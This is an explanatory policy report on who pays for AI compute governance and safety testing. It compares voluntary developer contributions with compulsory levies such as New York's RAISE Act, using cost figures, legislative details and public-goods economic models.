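# Sharing the costs of AI compute governance among developers: self-assessed contributions or fixed shares

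## What is to be paid for, and what are the two ways of dividing the bill?

Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres needed to develop it. "Compute" means computing power, measured in chips or in the operations they perform. Companies use it to train and run AI models. A government practises compute governance when it makes companies report very large training runs, keeps a register of who holds the most advanced chips, or inspects data centres.

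This oversight costs money, and so does testing the models trained in the data centres. Much of the work benefits frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) whether or not they help pay for it, so someone has to decide how to divide the bill. Each developer could set its own contribution, or a rule could fix a compulsory share for each, as New York has done in the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI.

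### Why oversight attaches to chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for compute governance on the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to track. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. It is also quantifiable, and a handful of firms control its supply. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls.

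Two of these properties also matter for the bill. Outsiders can count compute, so it could be the basis for dividing costs. Suppliers can withhold chips, which gives a government a way to make developers pay. Belfield suggests that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of state-of-the-art chips only if it submits to oversight. Governments could also make that access conditional on paying the bill.

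Sastry and colleagues point out that compute governance can miss small, specialised models that are dangerous without using much compute, and that monitoring can leak personal data and trade secrets. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which also keeps the list of possible payers short. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations in a single training run as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024, and expected international governance to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies. With so few payers, one refusal would leave a noticeable gap in funding, unlike one refusal to pay a tax spread over millions of people.

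### What there is to pay for

Testing is the cost with the best public figures. Evaluators test, for example, whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether its safeguards fail under pressure. They need skilled staff, access to the model and compute to run it. At least one evaluation used compute credits from the company being evaluated.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, has the largest published budget. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which it shares with other users and lists separately from its funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million but does not state over how many years.

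Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise its funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The Associated Press put the existing budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

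Nobody seems to know what the right figure would be. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis offered $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum as an amendment, then withdrew it on the ground that it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would require. Part of the difficulty is wages. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the same hearing that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. Developers therefore compete with the evaluators for staff, which raises the cost of their own oversight.

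The next cost is monitoring large clusters, which are sets of chips that work together as one system, to make sure that no one is using them for undeclared training runs. In Belfield's sketch of how this could work, companies would notify the government of their largest data centres and training runs, and auditors would receive continuing, anonymised reports of how the chips were being used. One technique is to send a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is occupied, not what it is working on. Such a scheme would create costs for both the auditor who sends the puzzles and the data centre that has to let them in.

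A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it went when it was sold. Belfield would give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and a documented chain of custody, with random audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues in its appendix that hidden data centres would be hard to find and recommends tracking the chips themselves, which is a reason to put the registry first. The work would grow with the industry. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 would use the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips.

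Inspectors would visit sites to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the hardware in the racks matched the usage reports. There is no AI inspectorate budget to consult, so the nearest comparison is the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. It received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary for that year, and the committee's bill in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise this to $414.2 million. The bureau polices exports of all kinds of sensitive goods, so its budget shows roughly what a national enforcement agency costs but is a poor estimate for chips alone.

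The bill also includes research on verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm what another says about its chips or models without having to trust it. The published sums are small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) records $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices attached to chips that would prove or enforce compliance with a rule, and a further $2–10 million expected from an announcement in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Both sums came from philanthropic funders, are more than a year old, and would pay for only the early stages of the work. The same paper proposes running pilot programmes first, then having top-class attackers try to break the devices, and only then manufacturing them.

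None of these figures is large compared with the cost of AI development. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later. Obernolte's $100 million would be one per cent of a $10 billion run. Developers can afford the items with known budgets, but a full inspection regime could cost far more than testing does, and no one has estimated how much.

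### Costs with one cause and costs with many beneficiaries

Some of this spending has an obvious payer. A company that trains a new model creates work for the evaluators who test it, so it is natural to bill that company. Other costs would be much the same however many companies there were. These include devising the test methods, maintaining a database of incidents in which AI systems did harm or nearly did, and carrying out the verification research.

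Suppose a testing centre costs $50 million a year to keep open, including its permanent staff and research on methods, and each model test adds $2 million. If six developers submit one model each, the total is $62 million. Test fees can recover $12 million from the developers whose models were tested, but the other $50 million cannot be traced to particular developers. A seventh developer would add only $2 million to the total, and could argue with some justification that the $50 million was being spent already. The original six could reply that the newcomer is using a centre they built. Accounting cannot settle this disagreement, and the choice between self-assessed contributions and compulsory shares matters most for costs of this kind.

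The two are hard to separate. A test of one company's model may reveal an attack that works on everyone's, in which case the company has paid for a warning that also helps its competitors. With inspections, the developer causes the cost by owning a great many chips, but it gains little because it already knows what its chips are doing. The inspection mainly reassures its rivals and the public. Charging whoever causes the cost and charging whoever benefits would then send the bill to different parties, so a funding scheme has to choose between the two principles or blend them.

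Economists call something a **public good** if one party can use it without leaving less for others and non-payers cannot easily be excluded. The AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, is an example because the institute publishes it as open source, so any developer can download it without taking anything away from the others. A **club good** is a shared good from which non-payers can be excluded. An incident database would be a club good if only paying members had the password.

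Turning a public good into a club good is sometimes an easy way to collect money, but it has a drawback for safety work. A developer without access to the incident database may repeat an accident that members already know how to avoid, and the damage, including any loss of public confidence, will affect others too.

**Free-riding** is benefiting from a shared good while paying less than that benefit would justify, expecting others to pay. Suppose two rival developers would both gain from a device that let each prove to the other that it was not conducting a secret training run. Once either has paid for the research and published the design, the other can use it for free, so each has a reason to wait. If both wait, the device is never developed, though it might have been worth more to each of them than its full cost. Free-riding requires no bad faith, since each company may sincerely want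 the device and still prefer that the other pay for it.

### Two questions about a payment

Who decides the amount a developer pays is a separate question from who supplies the figures behind it. Describing the choice as one between voluntary and compulsory payment conflates the two. A compulsory levy may still depend on figures that the developer reports about itself, so the developer keeps some influence over what it owes.

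| Arrangement | Who decides the amount? | Who supplies the figures? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free gift | The developer | Nobody; a gift needs none | A donation to a research fund |
| Payment based on a stated value | The developer, through its own statement | The developer | Each company says what an incident database is worth to it and pays a tenth of that |
| Levy on declared figures | Lawmakers or members, through a rule | The developer | A percentage of the revenue that the company reports |
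| Levy on independently measured figures | Lawmakers or members, through a rule | An outside party | A charge per chip, with the count taken from manufacturers' sales records |

The first two arrangements are self-assessed contributions, and the last two are fixed shares. "Fixed" refers to the rule; the sum can change every year as the company grows or shrinks.

OpenAI voluntarily pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the pledge along with support from Microsoft and others, which brought the project's total funding above £27 million. OpenAI did not have to explain how it chose the amount, and it could have given less or nothing.

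A developer still chooses how much it pays when a formula bases the payment on the value it states, although this method looks more systematic. In the table's example, a developer that says the database is worth $20 million to it pays $2 million. If it says $5 million, it pays $500,000 and can consult the same database, unless the members tie access to the payment.

Under a levy on declared figures, a developer can no longer lawfully choose to pay nothing. Suppose the rate is 0.1 per cent of revenue from AI. A company that reports $10 billion owes $10 million. If it can persuade its accountants that $4 billion of this came from something other than AI, it owes $6 million. Independent measurement removes that discretion, but someone has to be paid to do it. Compute is an attractive basis for the levy because, according to Sastry and colleagues, outsiders can easily measure and verify it.

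Many schemes are mixtures. Taxpayers pay the AI Security Institute's staff, while developers provide early access to their models, an in-kind contribution that appears in no budget. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect biological threats, combines £100 million of public money with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits look like the larger part, though supplying them may cost the companies much less than their face value. A proposed industry standards body could likewise draw on both dues and gifts. A levy on declared figures with occasional audits falls between the last two rows of the table, closer to one or the other depending on how frequent the audits are and what happens when they find a wrong figure.

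## Who pays for shared AI safety work today?

As of December 2026, most of the money spent on overseeing frontier AI comes from taxpayers or from companies that decide for themselves how much to spend. Developers have contributed to one common fund and are planning their own standards body. They are also hiring auditors individually under an agreement with the White House. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to pay a share of oversight costs.

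### Gifts to a common fund

Developers already pool money for safety research through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023. The Forum is an industry association founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The fund makes grants to independent researchers, mainly for new ways of evaluating models and of attacking them to find weaknesses. Its initial funding, which the Forum put at more than $10 million, came from the four companies and from philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn.

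The announcement gave only that combined total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the four companies gave equal amounts or more than the philanthropists did. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is easier to judge because the donor and the sum are both public. When donors publish only a total, nobody can criticise a particular company for giving little.

The sum is also small, roughly what the US government's testing centre receives in a year. The donors have no obligation to replace it once the researchers have spent it.

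### A standards body without a published budget

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a much bigger effort, in which an American standards body would write tests for frontier models and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. One model for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision and charges them fees. Hassabis says funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to attract world-class staff and pay for the compute used in large-scale tests.

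The proposal doesn't include a budget, a rule for dividing the cost among companies, or a source for the part that industry doesn't pay. Its definition of a "Frontier Lab" could determine which companies pay. A company would become a Frontier Lab when its models reached certain scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which the standards body would choose and keep updating. Developers of less capable models would be exempt. If only Frontier Labs paid, the body could gain a payer by lowering a threshold, which would create a conflict of interest when it needed money. Writing the threshold into law would avoid this problem, but the threshold would go out of date faster.

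Hassabis would start with voluntary testing, in which companies share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The proposal does not say whether payment would also become compulsory then. A company that dislikes its bill can leave a voluntary scheme, but few could give up the American market to avoid paying.

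For a while the government seemed likely to take part. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA. That effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported the plan in September, and said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

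According to a Chinese-language report by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The report covers candidates for chief executive in some detail but does not mention funding.

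The size of the bill and who pays it will depend largely on two questions that the working group had not settled in September. The first is whether the authority should test models itself. Writing reporting rules and accrediting auditors takes a modest staff, but testing takes scarce researchers and a lot of compute. Some members wanted to add tests to those that the American government's centre already runs, because they doubted the centre had the resources to keep up.

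The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta may not want to join anyway. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company thinks each developer should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

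If the three founders pay to accredit good auditors and Meta then hires one of those auditors, Meta would be free-riding, provided the accreditation was worth something to it. Meta could answer that it never asked for the scheme and had no say in its design. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry instead that the authority will become a barrier to entry, with open-source developers shut out of writing the standards. Charging those developers a fee would add to that worry, but exempting them would leave a few large companies paying the whole bill and probably holding most of the influence.

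FINRA is a good model for the authority's functions but a poor one for its funding. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so they cannot avoid its fees by resigning. Stan notes that nobody has specified the new authority's enforcement powers. If membership were not legally required, the authority could charge members only what they were willing to pay to stay. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new institution.

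### Each company hires its own auditor

The largest companies have agreed to arrange their own checks. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). It relies largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

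Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's (2026) summary of a White House statement. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. The commitments in that summary do not include a common fund or sharing of audit costs.

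The accord therefore sets a deadline for companies but lets them decide how much to spend. A company can meet it with a long audit that includes deep access to its systems or a short one based mostly on documents. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers, as saying that the work is getting harder because it is more difficult to understand why models act as they do as they become more powerful. If so, thorough audits will also become more expensive, and the price gap between good and poor audits will grow.

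Separate audits are a sensible way to pay for work specific to one company, such as checking its safeguards, but a wasteful way to pay for methods that every company needs. If a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its abilities cost $5 million to develop and $1 million to run on one company's models, six companies sharing the test would spend $11 million in total. If six auditors each developed their own, the total would be $36 million. Some duplication is useful because one auditor may catch what another misses, but under six separate contracts, auditors would also duplicate work where it doesn't help.

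Meta's signature fits its refusal to join a common scheme. Under the accord it only has to arrange checks on its own models.

With a law signed in July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a requirement doesn't necessarily determine how much a company must spend on audits.

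California State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would make major developers devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). This resembles a fixed share because a rule would set the minimum, but each developer would keep the money and spend it on its own research. A developer could meet the whole requirement with internal work that no other company or regulator ever saw, so the bill would not by itself pay for shared infrastructure.

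### What taxpayers cover

Government institutes do much of the safety testing that is meant to serve everyone. Legislatures and finance ministries set the budgets of Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and developers help pay for them only through general taxes.

Tax funding prevents free-riding among developers, since none of them can opt out. But people who neither build frontier models nor profit from them pay most of the cost. There is a case for this, because the public benefits when a test finds a dangerous flaw. Tax funding also makes the institutes compete with other public spending. Industry insiders complain that the American centre lacks the expertise and funding to examine the newest models properly, ETV Bharat reports, but companies that find the centre inadequate currently do not have to fund the shortfall.

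### New York's compulsory share

New York has chosen a fixed share, and the charge on developers is in section 1428 of the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

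Only a "large frontier developer" has to pay. Such a company must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test counts everything the corporate group sells, so a small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could meet it, while a start-up that had spent billions on training but had few customers would not. A federal bill from Representative Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, counts only what the operator earned from the AI system itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

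The RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid "the required share". The statement identifies the developer's owners, offices and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Because payment is a condition of doing business in the state, the obligation is stronger on paper than an ordinary debt.

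One sentence of the act governs how much each developer pays. It directs the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the act, including direct and indirect costs. "Pro rata" means "in proportion", but the sentence does not specify in proportion to what. Revenue or training compute would fit the wording equally well, and the choice could change a company's bill several times over. If there were only two payers, and they had used equal amounts of compute but one had nine times the other's revenue, the smaller company would pay 10 per cent of the total under a division by revenue and 50 per cent under a division by compute.

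Section 1429 allows the office that administers the act to make rules, so New York can settle the basis for developers' shares without passing another law. The sentence on shares also sets no cap or billing period. A developer could tell from the statute alone whether it had to pay, but not how much.

The assessment covers the cost of a small regulator. The new office will run a channel for reporting serious safety incidents and review the reports that developers send. It will receive confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks that large developers find in their internal use of models. It will also keep a public list of large developers and, from 2028, write an annual report. None of these duties involves testing models, inspecting data centres or researching verification. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the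 act does not create a common fund to pay those third parties. Most of the shared infrastructure therefore still needs another source of money.

Large developers will also pay for some work that others cause. Every frontier developer, including those with revenues below $500 million, has to report serious incidents, and the office has to review the reports, but only large developers share the expense. This spares young companies a bill but departs from the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. The subsidy is probably small, because so few developers are above 10²⁶ operations.

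The penalties for breaching this duty are weak. After notice and a hearing, the office may charge a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its statement or to correct false information in it. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. As written, the daily penalty does not apply to a developer that files correctly but does not pay.

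The office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" for unpaid shares, but the wording is ambiguous. DWT reads it as recovery of the unpaid assessments, in which case a company that refused to pay would risk little beyond what it already owed. If the amount is added to the debt, refusing would double the bill. The attorney general can seek much larger sums, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the listed grounds, such as unreported incidents and false statements, do not include non-payment. The main threat is therefore the ban on operating, but section 1428 provides no procedure for taking a non-payer's model off the market.

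The charge could also disappear before it becomes routine. According to DWT, the act may be a prime target of the federal government's campaign against state AI laws. If a court or Congress removed the act's obligations, the office would have little work to charge for.

### What Congress has proposed

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, uses New York's method but applies it to a much smaller cost. The bill's July text would bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

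| | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Bill before Congress |
| Who pays | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in group revenue in the previous year | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in group revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development |
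| What the charge covers | Administering the whole act | Administering the registration requirement |
| How to divide the total | "Pro rata", with no quantity named | No rule in the fee clause |
| Penalty for not paying on time | An amount equal to the assessments owed | $10,000 a day |

The federal definition would cover heavily funded start-ups that New York's excludes. For example, a company that had earned $60 million and spent $1 billion over three years would owe the federal fee but nothing to New York.

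New York's assessment covers more than the federal registration fee would, mainly because of one word. The assessment pays for administering "this article", meaning the entire act. The federal fee would pay for administering "this subsection", which deals only with collecting disclosure statements and publishing a list of those who have filed them. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, would have many other jobs. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* lists several, including licensing verification organisations, reviewing the act's thresholds and handling reports of safety incidents. The fee would not cover any of these.

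Each developer would still arrange the expensive checking directly with the firm it hires. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. Developers could pay their auditors, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the result, and auditor and developer could not hold a financial interest in each other. These rules would make it harder to buy a favourable report, but they would not stop a developer from choosing the cheapest qualified auditor or make developers share the cost of better methods.

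The bill may change. Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November that would let states keep more protective laws, but the new bill text had not appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Enacting that version could therefore weaken New York's charge and put only a registration fee in its place.

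A competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and bring in outsiders to check their work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not mention fees or identify who would pay the outsiders. The Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November, so they have time to decide how to fund this work.

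On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would regulate the most advanced AI development, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Two months earlier, according to MeriTalk, he said he did not trust voluntary commitments because there was "too much of a collective action problem" across the industry, and a company that put safety first risked falling behind its competitors.

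## How much would developers pay if each chose its own amount?

In economists' standard model of the "collective action problem" that Senator Schiff described, each party decides how much to give towards something that all of them will share. If AI developers behaved as the model assumes, the one that gains most from the shared work would pay for nearly all of it, and the total would be much too small. In experiments with real money, people give more than this at first, but their contributions tend to fall over time.

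### The best total for the group

A company buying chips for itself should keep buying until one more chip is worth no more than its price. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each user. A group of developers should therefore keep spending on shared safety work until the last dollar brings them a combined benefit of one dollar. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson's 1954 mathematical theory of public spending.

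The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* apply the condition to two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, choosing how large a flat to rent. Suppose an extra square metre costs $20 a month and is worth $12 to Cecil and $9 to Dorothy. They should rent the larger flat, though neither would pay for the extra metre alone.

In this example, four developers, A, B, C and D, could all use a shared testing programme. If they spend G million dollars on it in total, each gains b × ln(G) million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm and b measures how much the developer stands to gain: 60 for A, 40 for B, 25 for C and 15 for D. The logarithm means that returns diminish, since each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, about $42 million for A and $10 million for D.

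When contributions total G million dollars, one more dollar is worth b/G dollars to each developer. The four values of b add up to 140, so that dollar is worth 140/G dollars to the group. The best total for the group is $140 million, because at that point the last dollar contributed is worth exactly one dollar to the group.

### What they would spend instead

A developer that considers only its own gain will stop much earlier. A keeps paying until the total reaches $60 million, when another dollar would gain A only one dollar. At that total, another dollar is worth 67 cents to B, 42 cents to C and 25 cents to D, so none of them adds anything. A pays the whole $60 million, and the programme gets less than half of its best budget.

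Suppose B started by giving $40 million. A would add $20 million to reach its preferred total of $60 million. B's last few dollars would then be returning only 67 cents each to B, so B would cut back and A would make up the difference. This would continue until A was paying the full amount.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved under very weak assumptions that a model of this kind has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of payments that nobody wants to change given what the others pay. Developers therefore can't reach a more generous equilibrium just by trusting each other more. The total will rise only if something changes what each developer gains or loses by paying.

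The model leaves out bluffing. If A could convince the others that it would never pay, B would spend $40 million, and A would be better off using that smaller programme for free than paying for the larger one. Nobody could try this among thousands of contributors, but one of four could, and the total might then be even lower than the model predicts.

### Why the largest pays

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used the same reasoning to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each of which would buy some defence if it were alone. As allies, each also benefits from the defence the other buys. Big Atlantis buys until the combined total reaches the amount it would have wanted alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys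 none.

Small allies usually pay something, because a country that gets free defence has more money left and spends part of it on more defence. In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964, the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The United States had 60 per cent of the combined output of the 14 countries listed and about 71 per cent of their defence spending. But size did not fully explain the differences, since Portugal, the second-smallest economy on the list, spent 7.7 per cent of its national product.

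Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. When its members had to cut production to keep the price high, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, cut more than its share. OPEC is a closer parallel to AI than NATO is, because its members compete to sell the same product.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for an exception in times of extreme danger. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew, because it wanted all the military power it could get. A bad enough AI accident might have a similar effect on developers, at least for a while.

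Inequality among developers raises voluntary funding. If the four developers each had a b of 35, which gives the same sum of 140, together they would spend only $35 million. Voluntary funding could therefore shrink as smaller developers catch up with the leader, even if the industry needed the shared work just as much.

The table shows what each developer pays when it chooses its own amount and what it would pay if the four spent $140 million in total and split the bill in proportion to b.

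| Developer | b | Pays when choosing for itself ($m) | Pays towards the best total ($m) | Change in net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | +50.8 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 40 | −6.1 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 25 | −3.8 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 15 | −2.3 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 140 | +38.6 |

The group gains $38.6 million, but B, C and D each lose a little, because they already get a $60 million programme without paying for it. They would veto this deal if they could. All four would gain if A paid $80 million, B $30 million, C $19 million and D $11 million. A would then pay 57 per cent of the bill for 43 per cent of the benefit, so it would still subsidise the smaller developers, but less than before.

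### When a rival's gain is your loss

So far we have assumed that A doesn't mind helping its competitors. Suppose instead that each developer counts a quarter of its rivals' net gains (their benefits minus their payments) as its own loss. B, C and D have a combined b of 80, so A subtracts a quarter of that, 20, from its own b of 60 and decides as if its b were 40. A now stops at $40 million.

The figure for B falls to 15, and those for C and D turn negative. C and D would prefer a smaller programme even if they paid nothing, because the programme helps their larger rivals more than it helps them. The best total for the four together is still $140 million.

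The quarter is an invented number, and the right one probably depends on the work being funded. A database of past accidents might help every developer about equally, but a device that proves a company is not running secret training could be worth most to the company that customers trust least, and its rivals might be reluctant to pay for it.

### What happens when a levy meets a gift

In the version without rivalry, if a government makes B pay $10 million towards the programme, A will cut its own payment to $50 million, because it only wants the total to reach $60 million. The programme has no more money than before, and the levy has in effect moved $10 million from B to A. This is called **crowding out**, which happens when a compulsory payment reduces voluntary payments for the same purpose.

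The same thing happens if the government collects $50 million from all four developers, because A then adds only $10 million. A levy raises the total only if it brings in more than the developers would have given anyway, which in this example is $60 million. A levy of $100 million would produce a $100 million programme and end voluntary giving. A smaller levy would not fund any extra testing, but it may still be worth having if the aim is to divide the cost more fairly.

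Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that this holds quite generally. Small transfers of wealth among people who are already contributing leave the total unchanged, because those who gain money give more and those who lose it give less by the same amount. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that this fails when a transfer involves someone who wasn't contributing, or takes so much from a contributor that they stop giving. B was giving nothing, so in the general model A would put some of the $10 million it saved back into the programme and the total would rise slightly. The total stays at exactly $60 million in the example because we assumed that A's preferred total doesn't depend on how rich A is, which seems approximately true for a company with billions in revenue.

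The prediction is less definite when developers don't know how much the others value the work. Barbieri and Malueg found that with private information, a dollar of compulsory payment can reduce voluntary payments by a dollar, by less, or by more.

Crowding out also requires that the levy and the gifts pay for the same thing. New York's charge will fund an office that handles reports, while the AI Safety Fund pays for research on evaluations. A company would therefore have little reason to cut its research gifts because of the charge, though it might use the charge as an excuse to do so.

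B, C and D could do better than a small levy by subsidising A. Faias and colleagues describe results by several economists showing that contributors can all gain by subsidising one another's contributions. If B, C and D together paid 30 cents of every dollar spent on the programme, A would raise the total to about $86 million. A itself would still pay $60 million. The other three would pay about $26 million and gain about $28.5 million. If they split the payment in proportion to b, each would come out slightly ahead.

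Each of the three would still like the other two to provide the subsidy. The best rate also depends on what the programme is worth to each developer, which only that developer knows. Economists have designed schemes that reward truthful reports of such values.

### Models of the AI race

Economists have also modelled AI developers directly, usually by looking at how much they spend on making their own models safe. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect free-riding here too, but note that some safety work also improves a model's capabilities or needs advanced capabilities to carry out. A developer might willingly pay into a common fund but still refuse to share its best safety methods.

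Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster that hurts all of them. The payoff to developer i is

σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − rXᵢ

where σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, qᵢ is the chance that developer i wins a prize worth 1, dᵢ is its loss in a disaster, r is the price of compute and Xᵢ is the amount it buys.

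Safety is a public good in this model because the same σ appears in every developer's payoff. Suppose there are four identical developers, each with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that all four avoid one is about 66 per cent. If one developer raises its own chance to 95 per cent, the joint chance rises to about 69 per cent. All four benefit equally, so the developer that made the improvement gets only a quarter of the gain. If it diverted compute from performance to do so, it also made its rivals more likely to win.

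Jensen and colleagues found that making compute more expensive doesn't always make developers more careful. If developers are identical, it improves safety only if safety gets harder to achieve quickly enough as performance rises. The condition is θ > α/β, where θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 per cent, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. If α and β are equal, θ has to be above 1. A levy on compute would raise its price, so it could pay for more shared testing while leading developers to spend less on safety themselves. It could also lead them to spend more. There was little evidence on how safety responds to compute when they wrote, so we can't tell from the model which is more likely.

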